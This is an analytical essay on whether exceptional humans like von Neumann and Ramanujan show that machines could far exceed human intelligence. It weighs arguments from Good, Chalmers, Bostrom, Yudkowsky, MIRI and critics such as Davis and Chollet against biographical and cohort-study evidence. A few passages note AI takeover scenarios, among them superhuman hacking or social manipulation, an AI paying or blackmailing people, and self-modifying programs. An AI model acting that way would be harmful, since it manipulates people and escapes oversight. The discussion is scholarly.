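# Human genius as evidence that much more intelligent machines are possible

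## The argument and what it is meant to prove

The argument from human genius uses exceptionally intelligent people as evidence of how intelligent machines could become. One example is John von Neumann (1903–1957), the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing, and whom even the leading scientists of his day considered exceptionally clever. His brain was made of ordinary matter, so matter can be arranged to think far better than the average person does. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) also conclude that machines could think far better than any person. Critics accept the first conclusion but reject the second, arguing that von Neumann's example proves only that a mind can reach his level.

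The first step is an existence proof, which shows that something is possible by pointing to one actual case of it. One case is enough because a claim of possibility is so weak, and the same case refutes the claim that the thing is impossible. Before the first aeroplanes, for example, a pigeon was enough to prove that something heavier than air could fly. It did not show how to build a wing or what it would cost, and it was no evidence that anything could fly faster than sound, as some aircraft now do.

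Any brain can serve as evidence that machine intelligence is possible. The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris (2015), in *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, argues that matter can acquire general intelligence because the 1,200 cubic centimetres of it in a human head already have. The example of a genius is meant to show that matter can reach a higher level of intelligence than that of an ordinary brain.

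### Four premises, three conclusions

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Exceptional people exist, who think far better than the average person does.
2. Their ability comes from their physical brains.
3. What one physical system does, another physical system can do.
4. Nothing marks the ablest person so far as a maximum.

Hardly anyone disputes that exceptional people exist, but some people reject the premise about physical brains. Someone who believes that a nonphysical mind steers the brain can hold that no machine could reproduce the steering. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness. He finds little evidence for this stronger form of dualism, but leaves the question open.

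The premise about one physical system and another is trivial if the other system is an identical twin and substantial if it is a computer. Chalmers supports the substantial reading with an argument from emulation, which means simulating the brain's inner workings closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will in time be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be a human-level AI. Roger Penrose objects that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, and Hubert Dreyfus objects that the brain does not work by following rules for symbols. Chalmers replies that the machine need not be a conventional computer, and that if brains use unusual physics, engineers may use it too. John Searle objects that a perfect emulation might still have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence wholly by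 behaviour, which seems the right measure for a question about what machines could do.

The premise about the maximum, by contrast, is about a lack of evidence. Nobody has found a sign that the most able person who ever lived was as able as a mind can be, and genetics gives some reason not to expect one. Under an additive genetic model, in which each gene variant adds or subtracts a fixed small amount regardless of the other variants, a person with every helpful variant would be more able than anyone yet born. People also carry a mutation load, the harmful variants that selection has not yet removed. Still, the lack of evidence that humans have reached a limit does not show that the limit is far above them.

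Writers draw three conclusions from all this, often in one breath.

The *matching claim* is that a machine can be as capable as the most capable humans. It needs only the first three premises, so it follows from the existence proof alone. It does not cover when such a machine could be built or how much it would cost.

The *multiplying claim* is that people could also run a machine at that level faster, and in many copies. It rests on the matching claim and some facts about computers, chiefly that electronic circuits are fast and software is easy to copy. Von Neumann is not evidence for either fact, since there was only one of him and his brain ran at the speed of neurons. The multiplying claim does not depend on the premise about the maximum, and would still hold if von Neumann were the best thinker physics allows.

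The *exceeding claim* is that a machine could think much better than any human, not only faster or in greater numbers. This claim does depend on the premise about the maximum, but the modest form of the premise given above is too weak to support it. If von Neumann was not a maximum, then a better mind is possible, but it might be only slightly better. To establish "much better", one has to know that there is a lot of *headroom* and that designers can build machines that reach into it. Headroom is the distance, on a given task, between the best human performance and the best possible performance.

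Headroom differs from task to task. Noughts and crosses has none, because a careful child already plays perfectly. Mental arithmetic has an enormous amount. Nobody has measured the headroom in theoretical physics or persuasion. *Superintelligence*, a system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, would need headroom in a great many tasks.

Psychologists measure the *human range*, the span from ordinary to exceptional human performance on a task, in standard deviations (SD), the usual unit of spread in a population. One SD is 15 points on most IQ scales. But an IQ score places a person among other people, so it means very little beyond the end of the scale. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagines learning that some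 future AI has an IQ of 6,455 and remarks that we would have no idea what it could actually do. Games have better scales for this. In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts the results of their games, and the scale still works beyond the level of the best human.

### How the argument developed

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine, the kind the argument is meant to prove possible, as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The definition uses human cleverness only as a standard of comparison and leaves open whether anyone could build such a machine. Good also argued that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion"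 would follow. He had sketched the explosion earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), without taking a position on whether it would end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, asked where clever people fall on the full scale of intelligence. *My Childhood Role Model* (Yudkowsky 2008) draws that scale as a horizontal line three times. The first line runs from "Village Idiot" to "Einstein", which is how the scale looks in everyday life, where we deal only with other humans. In the second, which later writers took up, a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein are bunched near the left end, and the line continues to the right with nothing on it. The third spreads the same figures out evenly and adds an average human, a college professor and a "transhuman" among them. Yudkowsky uses it to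 show how he thinks some academics wrongly imagine the scale.

Yudkowsky says the line measures distance "in the space of brain designs". Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts (prefrontal cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum), though Einstein perhaps also had a few genetic "engine tweaks". The line has no unit and is not based on data. If it were based on a count of parts, the mouse should also be very close to Einstein, since mice have a hippocampus and a cerebellum too. If it measured contributions to physics, Einstein would be far to the right and the other three would all be at zero. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the chart with Einstein close to the village idiot in 2006, he told Yudkowsky that Einstein belonged way off on the right, which is correct on a scale of achievement.

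The empty stretch of Yudkowsky's line beyond Einstein illustrates the claim that minds could far exceed human genius, but doesn't argue for it. Yudkowsky fills it with planet-sized brains from science fiction, and admits in the same essay that this is generalising from fictional evidence. His better reasons are that evolution fitted human brains for hunting deer and arguing over food, and that multiplying two three-digit numbers takes a brain's full concentration, with trillions of synapses firing. This is good evidence that brains are inefficient at arithmetic, but weaker evidence that they are inefficient at physics. The short distance between the village idiot and Einstein may support the argument better than the empty space does. If a few tweaks to one design separate the two, then small changes can greatly increase ability, and further changes might increase it more. Whether genius is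 a matter of small tweaks is a question for genetics and brain science.

Chalmers found that the argument was missing a step. He distinguishes AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average human, from AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, which is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. To get from AI to AI+, he relies on an "extendible method", which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If AI comes from an extendible method, AI+ should follow soon after, unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it.

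Biological reproduction and brain emulation both fail Chalmers's test. Reproduction is the only method that has ever produced a genius, but Chalmers points out that getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Past a certain point, improving a brain emulation only makes it more faithful to the original. This is awkward for the argument from genius, because emulation is the most direct way to turn a genius into a machine, and a perfect emulation of von Neumann would be no more intelligent than he was. Chalmers does expect machine learning, artificial evolution and direct programming to be extendible, since people can keep improving a learning algorithm or a program after it first reaches human level. An opponent could still argue that human intelligence happens to be at a limit, or at a local maximum that is hard to improve on. Chalmers thinks neither is very plausible,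 but he has not disproved either.

Chalmers uses Good's intelligence explosion to argue for the last step, from AI+ to AI++. This assumes what he calls a "proportionality thesis", that more intelligence always brings proportionately more capacity to design intelligent systems. He also describes how the thesis could fail. Suppose that a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even over endless generations, the combined gains would level off about 21% above the starting point. The result would be an AI+ of a sort, but far short of AI++ as he defined it.

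Luke Muehlhauser's *Plenty of Room Above Us* (2011) gives some support to the premise that human geniuses are not the maximum of possible intelligence. He argues that the human level is an accident of constraints such as slow neurons and the size of skull that fits through a birth canal, rather than a natural plateau. Axons carry signals at 75 metres per second or less, and a machine can send them about four million times faster. The brain cannot rapidly carry out a computation that needs more than about a hundred steps in sequence. People are far from optimal at forming beliefs and pursuing goals, and they can barely inspect their own mental workings, let alone edit them. Geniuses share all these handicaps, which are therefore a better reason to think that von Neumann was not a maximum than anything in his life. However, some of them bear mainly on the multiplying claim, because faster signals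 and bigger hardware give more thinking, but it is disputed whether they also give better thinking.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much larger public and distinguished three ways in which a machine might be superhuman. It might do what people do but faster, it might be a collective of many smaller intellects, or it might have a higher quality of thought and manage tasks that humans in practice cannot. The first two belong to the multiplying claim and the last to the exceeding claim. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, acknowledges that nobody knows how smart a biological or synthetic mind can be. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reports that Bostrom nonetheless follows Yudkowsky's chart and thinks the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and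 a superintelligence.

Bostrom also has an argument that does not rely on geniuses. He writes that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that they filled that niche because they got there first. The reasoning is that a lineage that slowly becomes more intelligent will start a civilization as soon as it can, so the first species to do so should be among the least intelligent that could. This makes it unlikely that the typical human is close to a ceiling on intelligence. It is weaker evidence that von Neumann was far from one, because he was an unknown distance above the typical human.

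Harris's TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (2016) rests on three assumptions: that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will go on improving their machines, and that humans are not at or near a peak of intelligence. To support the third, Harris shows a chart of intelligence that runs from von Neumann through "you and me" to a chicken, and calls it overwhelmingly likely that the spectrum extends much further than anyone now conceives. He also makes a separate claim, that machines would exceed us "by virtue of speed alone". His example is a machine that is no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT but thinks a million times faster, and so does 20,000 years of work in a week.

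The arithmetic is about right, but the machine in the example never has a thought that the team could not have had. Chalmers stipulates that a gain in speed alone is not a gain in intelligence. The factor of a million is also somewhat doubtful. It compares electronic circuits with biochemical ones, and a program that needs thousands of operations to do the work of a single synapse would lose much of that advantage.

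Yudkowsky returned to the question with Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to the book's online supplement, *Humanity's Special Power*, the first chapter discusses whether machines can become smarter than humans and whether there is a practical limit to how smart anything can get. Yudkowsky's 2008 point was a remark about role models, while the book takes up the question at the start of an argument that building such machines would lead to human extinction.

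### The rebuttal

The rebuttal to this argument is that a genius shows that a mind can reach a certain level, but not how much further a designed system could go. This is logically correct. Someone who makes the rebuttal can still accept that machines could match geniuses, and can even believe that machines could exceed them, as long as the evidence for exceeding them doesn't come from geniuses.

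In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) calls the smallness of the gap between Einstein and the village idiot "true and important". But he denies that it supports Bostrom's expectation that AI will climb slowly from the level of a mouse to that of an ordinary person and then quickly reach Einstein's. Davis argues that whatever made Einstein exceptional is rare, so researchers know less about it than about the thinking everyone does, and a step that looks short on a scale of intelligence could be hard to engineer. He also doubts that size or speed would carry a machine past the human level. If one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower one can do everything the faster one can, given ten times as long. An elephant's brain is far larger than a mouse's, but elephants have nothing like human power. The AI researcher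 Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage quotes, wondered whether exponentially growing complexity creates a "wall" that stops human and machine intelligence at about the same place.

MIRI replied to Davis that if one generation of random genetic recombination can produce an Einstein, then engineers, who plan and design, should be able to do much more. This is partly right, because a blind process that produces a certain level of intelligence has probably not reached the highest level possible. But the recombination worked on a design that evolution had been refining for hundreds of millions of years, and engineers who start from a different design do not get the benefit of that refinement. The reply therefore gives a reason to expect some improvement on Einstein, but no way to estimate how much.

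MIRI's other reply is stronger, but it also weakens the argument from genius. The advantages that Bostrom lists for machines, such as editable software and vastly faster hardware, would be hard for biology to evolve, so their absence in animals is little evidence about whether they would work. By this reasoning, elephants are weak evidence about superintelligence, and so is Einstein. MIRI comes close to saying this when it sees no reason to expect the gap between advanced AI and humans to resemble the gap between Einstein and a median human. On that view, the exceeding claim needs support from evidence about machines and about the tasks themselves.

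### Which conclusion the risk arguments need

Arguments for catastrophic risk need either the multiplying claim or the exceeding claim. The matching claim alone is not enough, because one artificial von Neumann would only add one more brilliant researcher. In Bostrom's takeover scenarios, as the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 8* summarise them, an AI's skill at strategy, hacking or social manipulation counts as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. A machine that thought much better than anyone might reach that level most directly, and it would also be the hardest to supervise, since people could not follow its reasons. MIRI argues that speed would be enough to worry about even if large gains in quality proved impossible, so refuting the exceeding claim would not rule out the danger. AI scientists working a million times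 faster than people would make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour, and MIRI compares this advantage to that of a person sent back a thousand years with all of today's knowledge and technology. MIRI concedes that faster thinking would not remove the delays of physical work, such as building a particle accelerator needed for a discovery.

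## Exceptional people: biographies and cohort studies

The argument from genius starts from the premise that some people think far better than the average person. Biographies give the most vivid evidence for this, though much of it is hearsay. Cohort studies, in which researchers pick a group of people by test score or achievement and record what they did in life, are more reliable.

### Von Neumann and his witnesses

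Paul Halmos, a mathematician who had been von Neumann's assistant, collected stories about him in *The Legend of John von Neumann* (1973). Halmos warns that many are "undocumented and unverifiable", but he also describes a few things he saw himself. In one lecture, von Neumann remarked that the objects under discussion could be finite or infinite, and discrete or continuous, and that all four combinations occur. Then he wondered aloud whether they really do. Halmos and others in the audience, who had been learning the subject from him for some time, checked the cases in their heads at about two seconds each, perhaps ten seconds in all. Von Neumann had his answer after two seconds and was two sentences further into the lecture before they caught up.

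That is roughly a fivefold advantage in speed over trained mathematicians in von Neumann's own field, which is impressive but much smaller than the advantage described in legends about him.

Halmos names no witness for the more famous feats, and some of them are less remarkable than they sound. In one story, von Neumann raced his new electronic computer to find something like the smallest power of 2 whose fourth digit from the right is 7, and he won. The answer is 2^21, or 2,097,152, which anyone who knows the powers of 2 by heart can find in a few seconds. In another story, two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly shuttles between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. The quick solution is that they meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. Von Neumann answered instantly and said that he had summed the infinite series. That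 series is easy to sum, because the fly's first leg is 12 miles and each later leg is a fifth as long as the one before, which gives 12/(1 − 1/5) = 15. Many mathematicians could do that in their heads, though perhaps not instantly.

A story from the Aberdeen Proving Ground, a US Army test site, is harder to dismiss. A young scientist there had spent half a day working out one case of a complicated formula with a desk calculator. Von Neumann, muttering to himself, had almost reached the same answer after several minutes when the young man, as a joke, called it out first.

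Von Neumann's colleagues were such good judges that their opinions of him carry more weight than any single feat. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) quotes several of them, including three physicists who won Nobel Prizes. Enrico Fermi told a former student that von Neumann was as much faster than Fermi as Fermi was than the student. Eugene Wigner, who had known Planck, Heisenberg, Dirac and Einstein, said that none of them had a mind "as quick and acute". Hans Bethe thought that von Neumann's brain suggested "another species, an evolution beyond man". George Pólya, who taught von Neumann, called him the only student he was ever afraid of, because von Neumann would come up after a lecture with the solution to a problem that Pólya had just described as unsolved.

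Most of this testimony is about speed rather than depth. Wigner thought that Einstein had a deeper understanding and a more original mind than von Neumann. The distinction matters because the multiplying claim already covers faster versions of ordinary experts. Stronger evidence for the exceeding claim would be people whose ideas their colleagues could not have reached with any amount of extra time, but that is much harder for a witness to observe.

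Von Neumann's publications are evidence of his ability that does not depend on anyone's memory. At 20 he published the definition of ordinal numbers that mathematicians still use. In 1928 he proved the minimax theorem, the foundation of game theory. He used an unpublished result about measure, which Alfréd Haar had shown him, to solve an important case of one of David Hilbert's famous problems, and their two papers appeared in the same journal issue. Halmos counts over 150 papers by von Neumann, about 60 in pure mathematics, 20 in physics and 60 in applied mathematics.

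Halmos also records that von Neumann had gaps in his knowledge of number theory and topology, and once had to ask what a diagram on a blackboard meant, although most graduate students would have recognised it as a torus.

### Stories that grew

Many of the stories became more impressive with retelling, as the neuroscientist Erik Hoel shows in an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective. Herman Goldstine, a mathematician who worked with von Neumann on early computers, wrote that von Neumann could perfectly recall anything he had read. Goldstine tested this by asking him how *A Tale of Two Cities* began, and von Neumann recited the first chapter for ten or fifteen minutes until Goldstine stopped him. Hsu quotes the story and credits von Neumann with a photographic memory. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Ananyo Bhattacharya's biography of von Neumann, the reviewer gives the story some credence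 because it comes directly from Goldstine. But Hoel cites Norman Macrae's biography, which says von Neumann had memorized the opening of that same book to improve his English before he moved to America.

So Goldstine probably did hear the recital, and reciting a dozen pages some twenty years after learning them is still remarkable. But he was wrong about what it proved, because he hadn't seen the preparation. Even a first-hand witness can make that kind of mistake.

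Another story says that von Neumann could divide eight-digit numbers in his head at the age of six. Hoel traces Wikipedia's version to a popular book from 2007, and thinks its author garbled a line in Macrae. That line is about multiplication and seems to describe von Neumann as an adult, and Macrae himself warns that it is half wrong. The division story can't have started with that line, because Halmos had already printed it in 1973. But Halmos included it among the stories he could not vouch for, so it still has no witness. He also mentioned a rumour that von Neumann could memorise a column of the telephone book on sight, which a 1993 book presented as a fact about his childhood.

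Von Neumann also got credit for other people's work. Computer scientists call the standard design of a computer the "von Neumann architecture", after a report he wrote on a planned machine called EDVAC. The engineers John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert had already been working on that design and had explained it to him, but Goldstine circulated the report with only von Neumann's name on the title page. The name gives von Neumann too much credit, although he restated the ideas in more abstract terms and probably added some of his own.

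Hoel's larger claim is that education explains much of what people attribute to von Neumann's brain. Von Neumann's family was rich and employed German, French and Italian governesses. His father ran mealtimes as seminars where each family member presented a subject. Michael Fekete, a mathematician at the University of Budapest, tutored him regularly through his eight years of secondary school, and the two wrote von Neumann's first paper together, on Fekete's speciality. Several of his other tutors were also distinguished mathematicians.

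All this must have helped. However, Wigner, who was a year ahead of von Neumann at the same school and learned from the same celebrated mathematics teacher, said that nobody he knew had a mind as quick as von Neumann's. Hoel accepts that von Neumann was a genius and a child prodigy, but rejects the idea that he had a superhuman brain that would have produced the same career anywhere.

### Ramanujan

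Srinivasa Ramanujan (1887–1920) had almost none of von Neumann's advantages. He grew up poor in southern India, taught himself mathematics largely from a book that listed thousands of results with little proof, and failed his college examinations because he neglected every other subject. In 1913, while working as a clerk in Madras, he wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy and enclosed more than a hundred results. Hardy recognised some of them and proved others with effort, but he later wrote that a few "defeated me completely".

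Ramanujan's letters survive, as do notebooks containing thousands of results, which later mathematicians checked and found mostly correct. So the evidence for his ability is better than the evidence for most of the stories about von Neumann. Because Ramanujan lacked training, he made some false claims about prime numbers and spent years rediscovering things that European mathematicians already knew.

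The best-known anecdote about Ramanujan comes from Hardy, who visited him in hospital and remarked that his taxi's number, 1729, was dull. Ramanujan replied that it is the smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). As with von Neumann and Dickens, preparation explains part of the speed of his reply, since Ramanujan had already studied such sums in his notebooks.

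### What the doubts affect

The existence proof holds despite all of these doubts. Exaggerated anecdotes are a reason to lower one's estimate of how far von Neumann stood above his colleagues, but the proof doesn't depend on that estimate. It requires only that someone could do what almost nobody else can, and the published mathematics of either man is enough to show this.

Tutoring doesn't affect this argument either, because a well-taught brain is still a physical system. But it does affect what engineers would have to reproduce. If much of von Neumann's ability came from teaching, a machine with his raw capacity but no equivalent of his education would fall well short of him. That may not be much of an obstacle, since engineers can train a machine on far more material than any tutor can give a child.

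The importance of opportunity slightly strengthens the argument. Ramanujan nearly went unnoticed, and nobody knows how many people of similar ability were never noticed at all. The most able person on record is therefore probably not the most able person who ever lived, which supports the premise that there is no evidence that the highest ability on record is the highest possible.

The doubts are a bigger problem for the claim that a small change to a brain turns an ordinary person into a genius. To use von Neumann as evidence for that claim, we would need to know how much of the difference between him and an ordinary person came from his brain, and his biography can't separate that from the effects of his upbringing.

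### Cohort studies

In *The Making of a Scientist* (1952), the psychologist Anne Roe studied 64 eminent scientists, mostly in their forties, including the chemist Linus Pauling, the physicist Luis Alvarez and the psychologist B. F. Skinner. She gave them a test hard enough to distinguish between very high scorers. Hsu reports that the median scores on the verbal and mathematical parts were both around 4 standard deviations above the mean, a level that about one person in 30,000 reaches. But the verbal scores varied widely, from an IQ of about 121 to about 177 by Roe's own conversion.

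Roe chose scientists who were already eminent, so although they tended to have extremely high scores, her study doesn't show that people with such scores tend to become eminent scientists. The United States had roughly 100 million adults at the time, so more than 3,000 of them would have had scores as rare as one in 30,000, and most were not eminent scientists.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) avoids this problem by starting from test scores. Its researchers gave gifted children a university entrance test at about age 13, admitted those in roughly the top 1% of ability, and followed them into middle age. A 2007 analysis by Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow covered 2,409 participants over more than 25 years. Everyone in the sample is gifted, so the most useful comparison is between its top and bottom quarters. If ability stopped mattering above some threshold,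 the two quarters should do about equally well.

Hsu reports that within the top 1% sampled by the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), the top quarter strongly outperformed the bottom quarter in doctorates, scientific and literary publications, patents and tenure at research universities. He regards SMPY as one of the best arguments that differences in test scores still matter at the far end of the scale. Hsu also says that the top quarter scored at the one-in-10,000 level or above. The top quarter of the top 1% is one person in 400, so his figure can be right only if the sample contained far more of the highest scorers than a random draw from the top 1% would.

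In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), the economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule studied an even more select group, teenagers who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Each country sends at most six competitors, so all of them are exceptional. They found that each additional point, out of a possible 42, was associated with 2.6% more mathematical publications later in life and 4.5% more citations. If those percentages compound, ten more points correspond to about 30% more publications and 55% more citations. Gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as people with PhDs from top-ten mathematics departments.

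They also measured the effect of opportunity. Competitors from low-income countries later published 34% less than those from high-income countries with the same scores, and received 56% fewer citations. This confirms that a person's output is a poor measure of ability, and suggests that there are more people like Ramanujan than appear in histories of mathematics.

In *The Social Origins of Inventors* (2017), Philippe Aghion and three co-authors combined Finnish income and patent records with scores from the intelligence tests that the military gives to conscripts, who include most men in the country. Men with higher scores were more likely to become inventors, both directly and because they got more education. The pattern held when the researchers compared brothers close in age, which removes much of the influence of the family. A father's income also mattered, but much less after the researchers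 accounted for the parents' education and the son's score.

Together, these studies suggest that the returns to ability continue about as far up as anyone has measured them. But they don't show that the returns increase at higher levels of ability, and part of the effect may come from competition. Universities have a limited number of tenured posts and give them to whoever ranks highest, so a small advantage in ability can decide who gets one. Publications and citations depend somewhat less on competition, and there the gain from ten more Olympiad points was well short of a doubling.

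None of the studies says anything about the returns to ability beyond the best human.

### Why output is so unequal

The gain from an Olympiad point looks modest beside the total spread in scientific output. William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor who later became notorious for his racist views, found in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957) that some scientists publish at least fifty times as fast as others. He pointed out that people differ far less in simpler activities, such as running a mile or speaking quickly. Using the same kind of data, Zener (1968) reported that more than a third of the professional staff in a typical large laboratory published nothing in four years, while a very small fraction wrote a large share of the papers.

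Shockley explained the spread in scientists' output by proposing that output depends on multiplying a person's scores on several factors, rather than adding them. To publish a paper, a scientist has to find a good problem, work on it effectively, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write, write well enough, learn from criticism, submit the paper, and persist with revisions. If output depended on a single trait with a bell-curve distribution, the most productive scientists would have to be extremely far from the average in that trait.

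Suppose that one scientist is 50% better than another on each of the eight factors. The ratio of their outputs is then

1.5^8 ≈ 26.

A ratio of fifty would require an advantage of about 63% on each factor. *The range of human intelligence*, a survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, cites a more cautious ratio from Shockley's paper, at least ten between the most and least productive researchers in a laboratory. A ratio of ten would require an advantage of only a third on each factor.

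Multiplication also explains the shape of the distribution. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. Output then follows a log-normal distribution, in which most people produce little and a few produce an enormous amount. The essay *Leaky Pipelines* uses Shockley's model to show that extreme output does not require people who are many standard deviations from the norm. The model also explains why some people publish nothing, because one factor near zero brings the whole product near zero, however good the others are.

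So a huge difference in achievement is weak evidence of a huge difference in ability. Several of Shockley's factors depend on persistence or temperament, not intelligence. Von Neumann, for example, was persistent as well as intelligent. His second wife called his capacity for work "practically unlimited", and Halmos saw him keep rewriting their joint paper until the typescript grew from 12 pages to about 30.

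The model offers some conditional support for the exceeding claim. If engineers could build a machine that was 50% better than the best human on each of eight such factors, it would produce about 26 times as much, so a machine could do much better work without being enormously better at any one part of it. But this support depends on whether such a machine can be built. Shockley's data come from humans, and they don't show that anything can be 50% better than the best human at choosing problems.

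### The problem of scale

Writers often ask how much more able von Neumann was than an average person. An IQ score can't be used to work this out because it measures rank. Psychologists give a test to a large sample, put the results in order, and assign scores that follow a bell curve. A score of 145 (+3 SD) means that about one person in 740 does as well or better, not that the test-taker is 45% more intelligent than average.

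Hsu suggests that von Neumann might have been at +6 SD, a level reached by about one person in a billion. No test could confirm this, because nobody can test billions of people to find out what score is that rare. About 2.5 billion people were alive in 1950, so the estimate would make von Neumann one of the two or three most able people alive. Wigner and Bethe had already said roughly the same, and the estimate doesn't show whether he was far ahead of the next person or only just ahead.

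Achievement is no better as a measure of how much people differ in ability. In Shockley's calculation, one scientist produces 26 times as much as another. One could say that their abilities are 1.5 and 1 and that output rises with the eighth power of ability, or that their abilities are 26 and 1 and that output is proportional to ability. The gap in ability is small in the first description and large in the second, but no fact about the two scientists' work could show which is right, because both are the same model with different scales for ability.

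But the two descriptions give different predictions for a third mind that is as far above the better scientist as that scientist is above the other. On the first scale, its ability is 2 and its output is 2^8 = 256. On the second, its ability and output are both 51, so the two predictions for output differ by a factor of five.

The same problem affects several claims in this debate. Hsu writes that some possible combination of human genes would produce a person as far beyond von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond a normal human. Chalmers defines AI++ as AI that is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Neither statement has a definite meaning until someone specifies what the distance is measured in.

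Even with an agreed scale, a wide human range would not show how far performance could rise above the best human's, or whether it could rise at all. AI Impacts gathered evidence that the human range is wide on many tasks. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and about four times as fast over a mile, but these gaps do not show that people could run several times faster than the world record.

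AI Impacts makes a similar point about brains, noting that breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but adding a random part wouldn't necessarily make it better. If people differ in ability mostly because of small faults in a shared design, then the gap between an average person and a genius shows how much it helps to have fewer faults, but is little evidence of what a better design could do. Genetic evidence is needed to tell whether faults are the main cause.

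### Genius and power

Some critics of the idea of superintelligence accept that geniuses exist but deny that genius brings much power. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued this in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. If the brain mainly determined which problems a person could solve, he wrote, people with extreme IQs would solve problems thought unsolvable and would "take over the world", but he thinks they do neither. He concludes that the environment is the main limit on what a mind can achieve. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago had nothing to read and little to learn, he argues, and an AI with a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more today than a clever human does.

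Von Neumann's life gives Chollet some support. He founded game theory, yet Halmos says he usually lost at poker. He had more political influence than almost any other scientist, helped to design the atomic bomb, and served on the US Atomic Energy Commission. But no president started the preventive war against the Soviet Union that he appeared at times to favour.

In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky answers Chollet's claim that geniuses don't solve outstanding problems by quoting the computer scientist Scott Aaronson: "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" This seems right, though Chollet could still make the narrower claim that geniuses don't gain power in proportion to their intelligence.

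Yudkowsky's main reply is that geniuses are a poor guide to what a very different mind could do. Einstein's brain was not 100 times as large as other people's or 10,000 times as fast, and all humans share the same basic brain design. Von Neumann would have been just as he was whether or not a machine with a far bigger and faster brain could transform the world, so his example is not evidence either way. Yudkowsky adds that someone who had studied only chimpanzees could have noticed that even the cleverest never built a rocket, but would have been wrong to infer that no human could reach the Moon.

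This is a good answer to Chollet, but it has the same drawback as MIRI's reply to Davis. If we can learn almost nothing about machines from von Neumann's failure to take over the world, we can also learn almost nothing from his successes about how far machines could surpass him.

It also leaves part of Chollet's point unrefuted. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster while their computers stay the same. He suggests that progress might speed up only 50-fold, because the researchers would have to wait for their experiments. The figure is a guess, but Yudkowsky is conceding that the surroundings can keep most of a gain in thinking speed from speeding up progress. Anyone who relies on the multiplying claim has to allow for that.

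The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made a more comic version of the objection in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence* (Idle Words). He said that Stephen Hawking, then one of the most brilliant people alive, could not have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier. Einstein, who was able-bodied, would have had to use force, and the cat might have resisted him fairly well. Cegłowski also cited the Australian soldiers who set out to massacre emus with machine guns in the 1930s and failed as the birds scattered. He added that his cleverest friend, a former roommate, mostly lay around playing computer games.

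These objections concern the danger of superintelligence, not its possibility. Cegłowski says in the same talk that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level, and that the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart. A machine could be far better than Einstein at physics and still be unable to get its way. The claim that machines can exceed human intelligence would then be true but less alarming than many people think.

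The cat example is a rather weak argument about danger. In its reply to Cegłowski, MIRI points out that people are much easier to influence through words than cats are, because people act on reasons, take jobs and can be blackmailed. A program with an internet connection could pay someone to put the cat in the carrier. MIRI also notes that people got better at killing rats over repeated encounters, moving from clubs to traps and poison. Humans decide where most pet cats live, what they eat and whether they breed. But no single owner worked out how to do all that, which gives some support to Chollet's view that power comes more from accumulated culture than from individual brains.

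The roommate's case also raises the possibility that a very capable mind might not want to do much. MIRI accepts that humans don't pursue goals without limit, and takes this as a hint that designers could build AI systems with limited ambitions too. It doubts that they would by default, since a system that solves a wide range of problems is more profitable than one that plays games all day.

The writer Ted Chiang, quoted in Hoel's *Superintelligence is a free lunch* (The Intrinsic Perspective), makes a related objection to Good's intelligence explosion. Many people have an IQ of 130 and some have an IQ of 160, but none of them has ever been able to raise another person's IQ from 70 to 100. But people fail at this at least partly because they can't rewire a living brain. As MIRI argues in its reply to Cegłowski, someone who discovered a better way to build neurons could not install it in their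 own head, while a program that found a faster way to do its calculations could update itself and restart.

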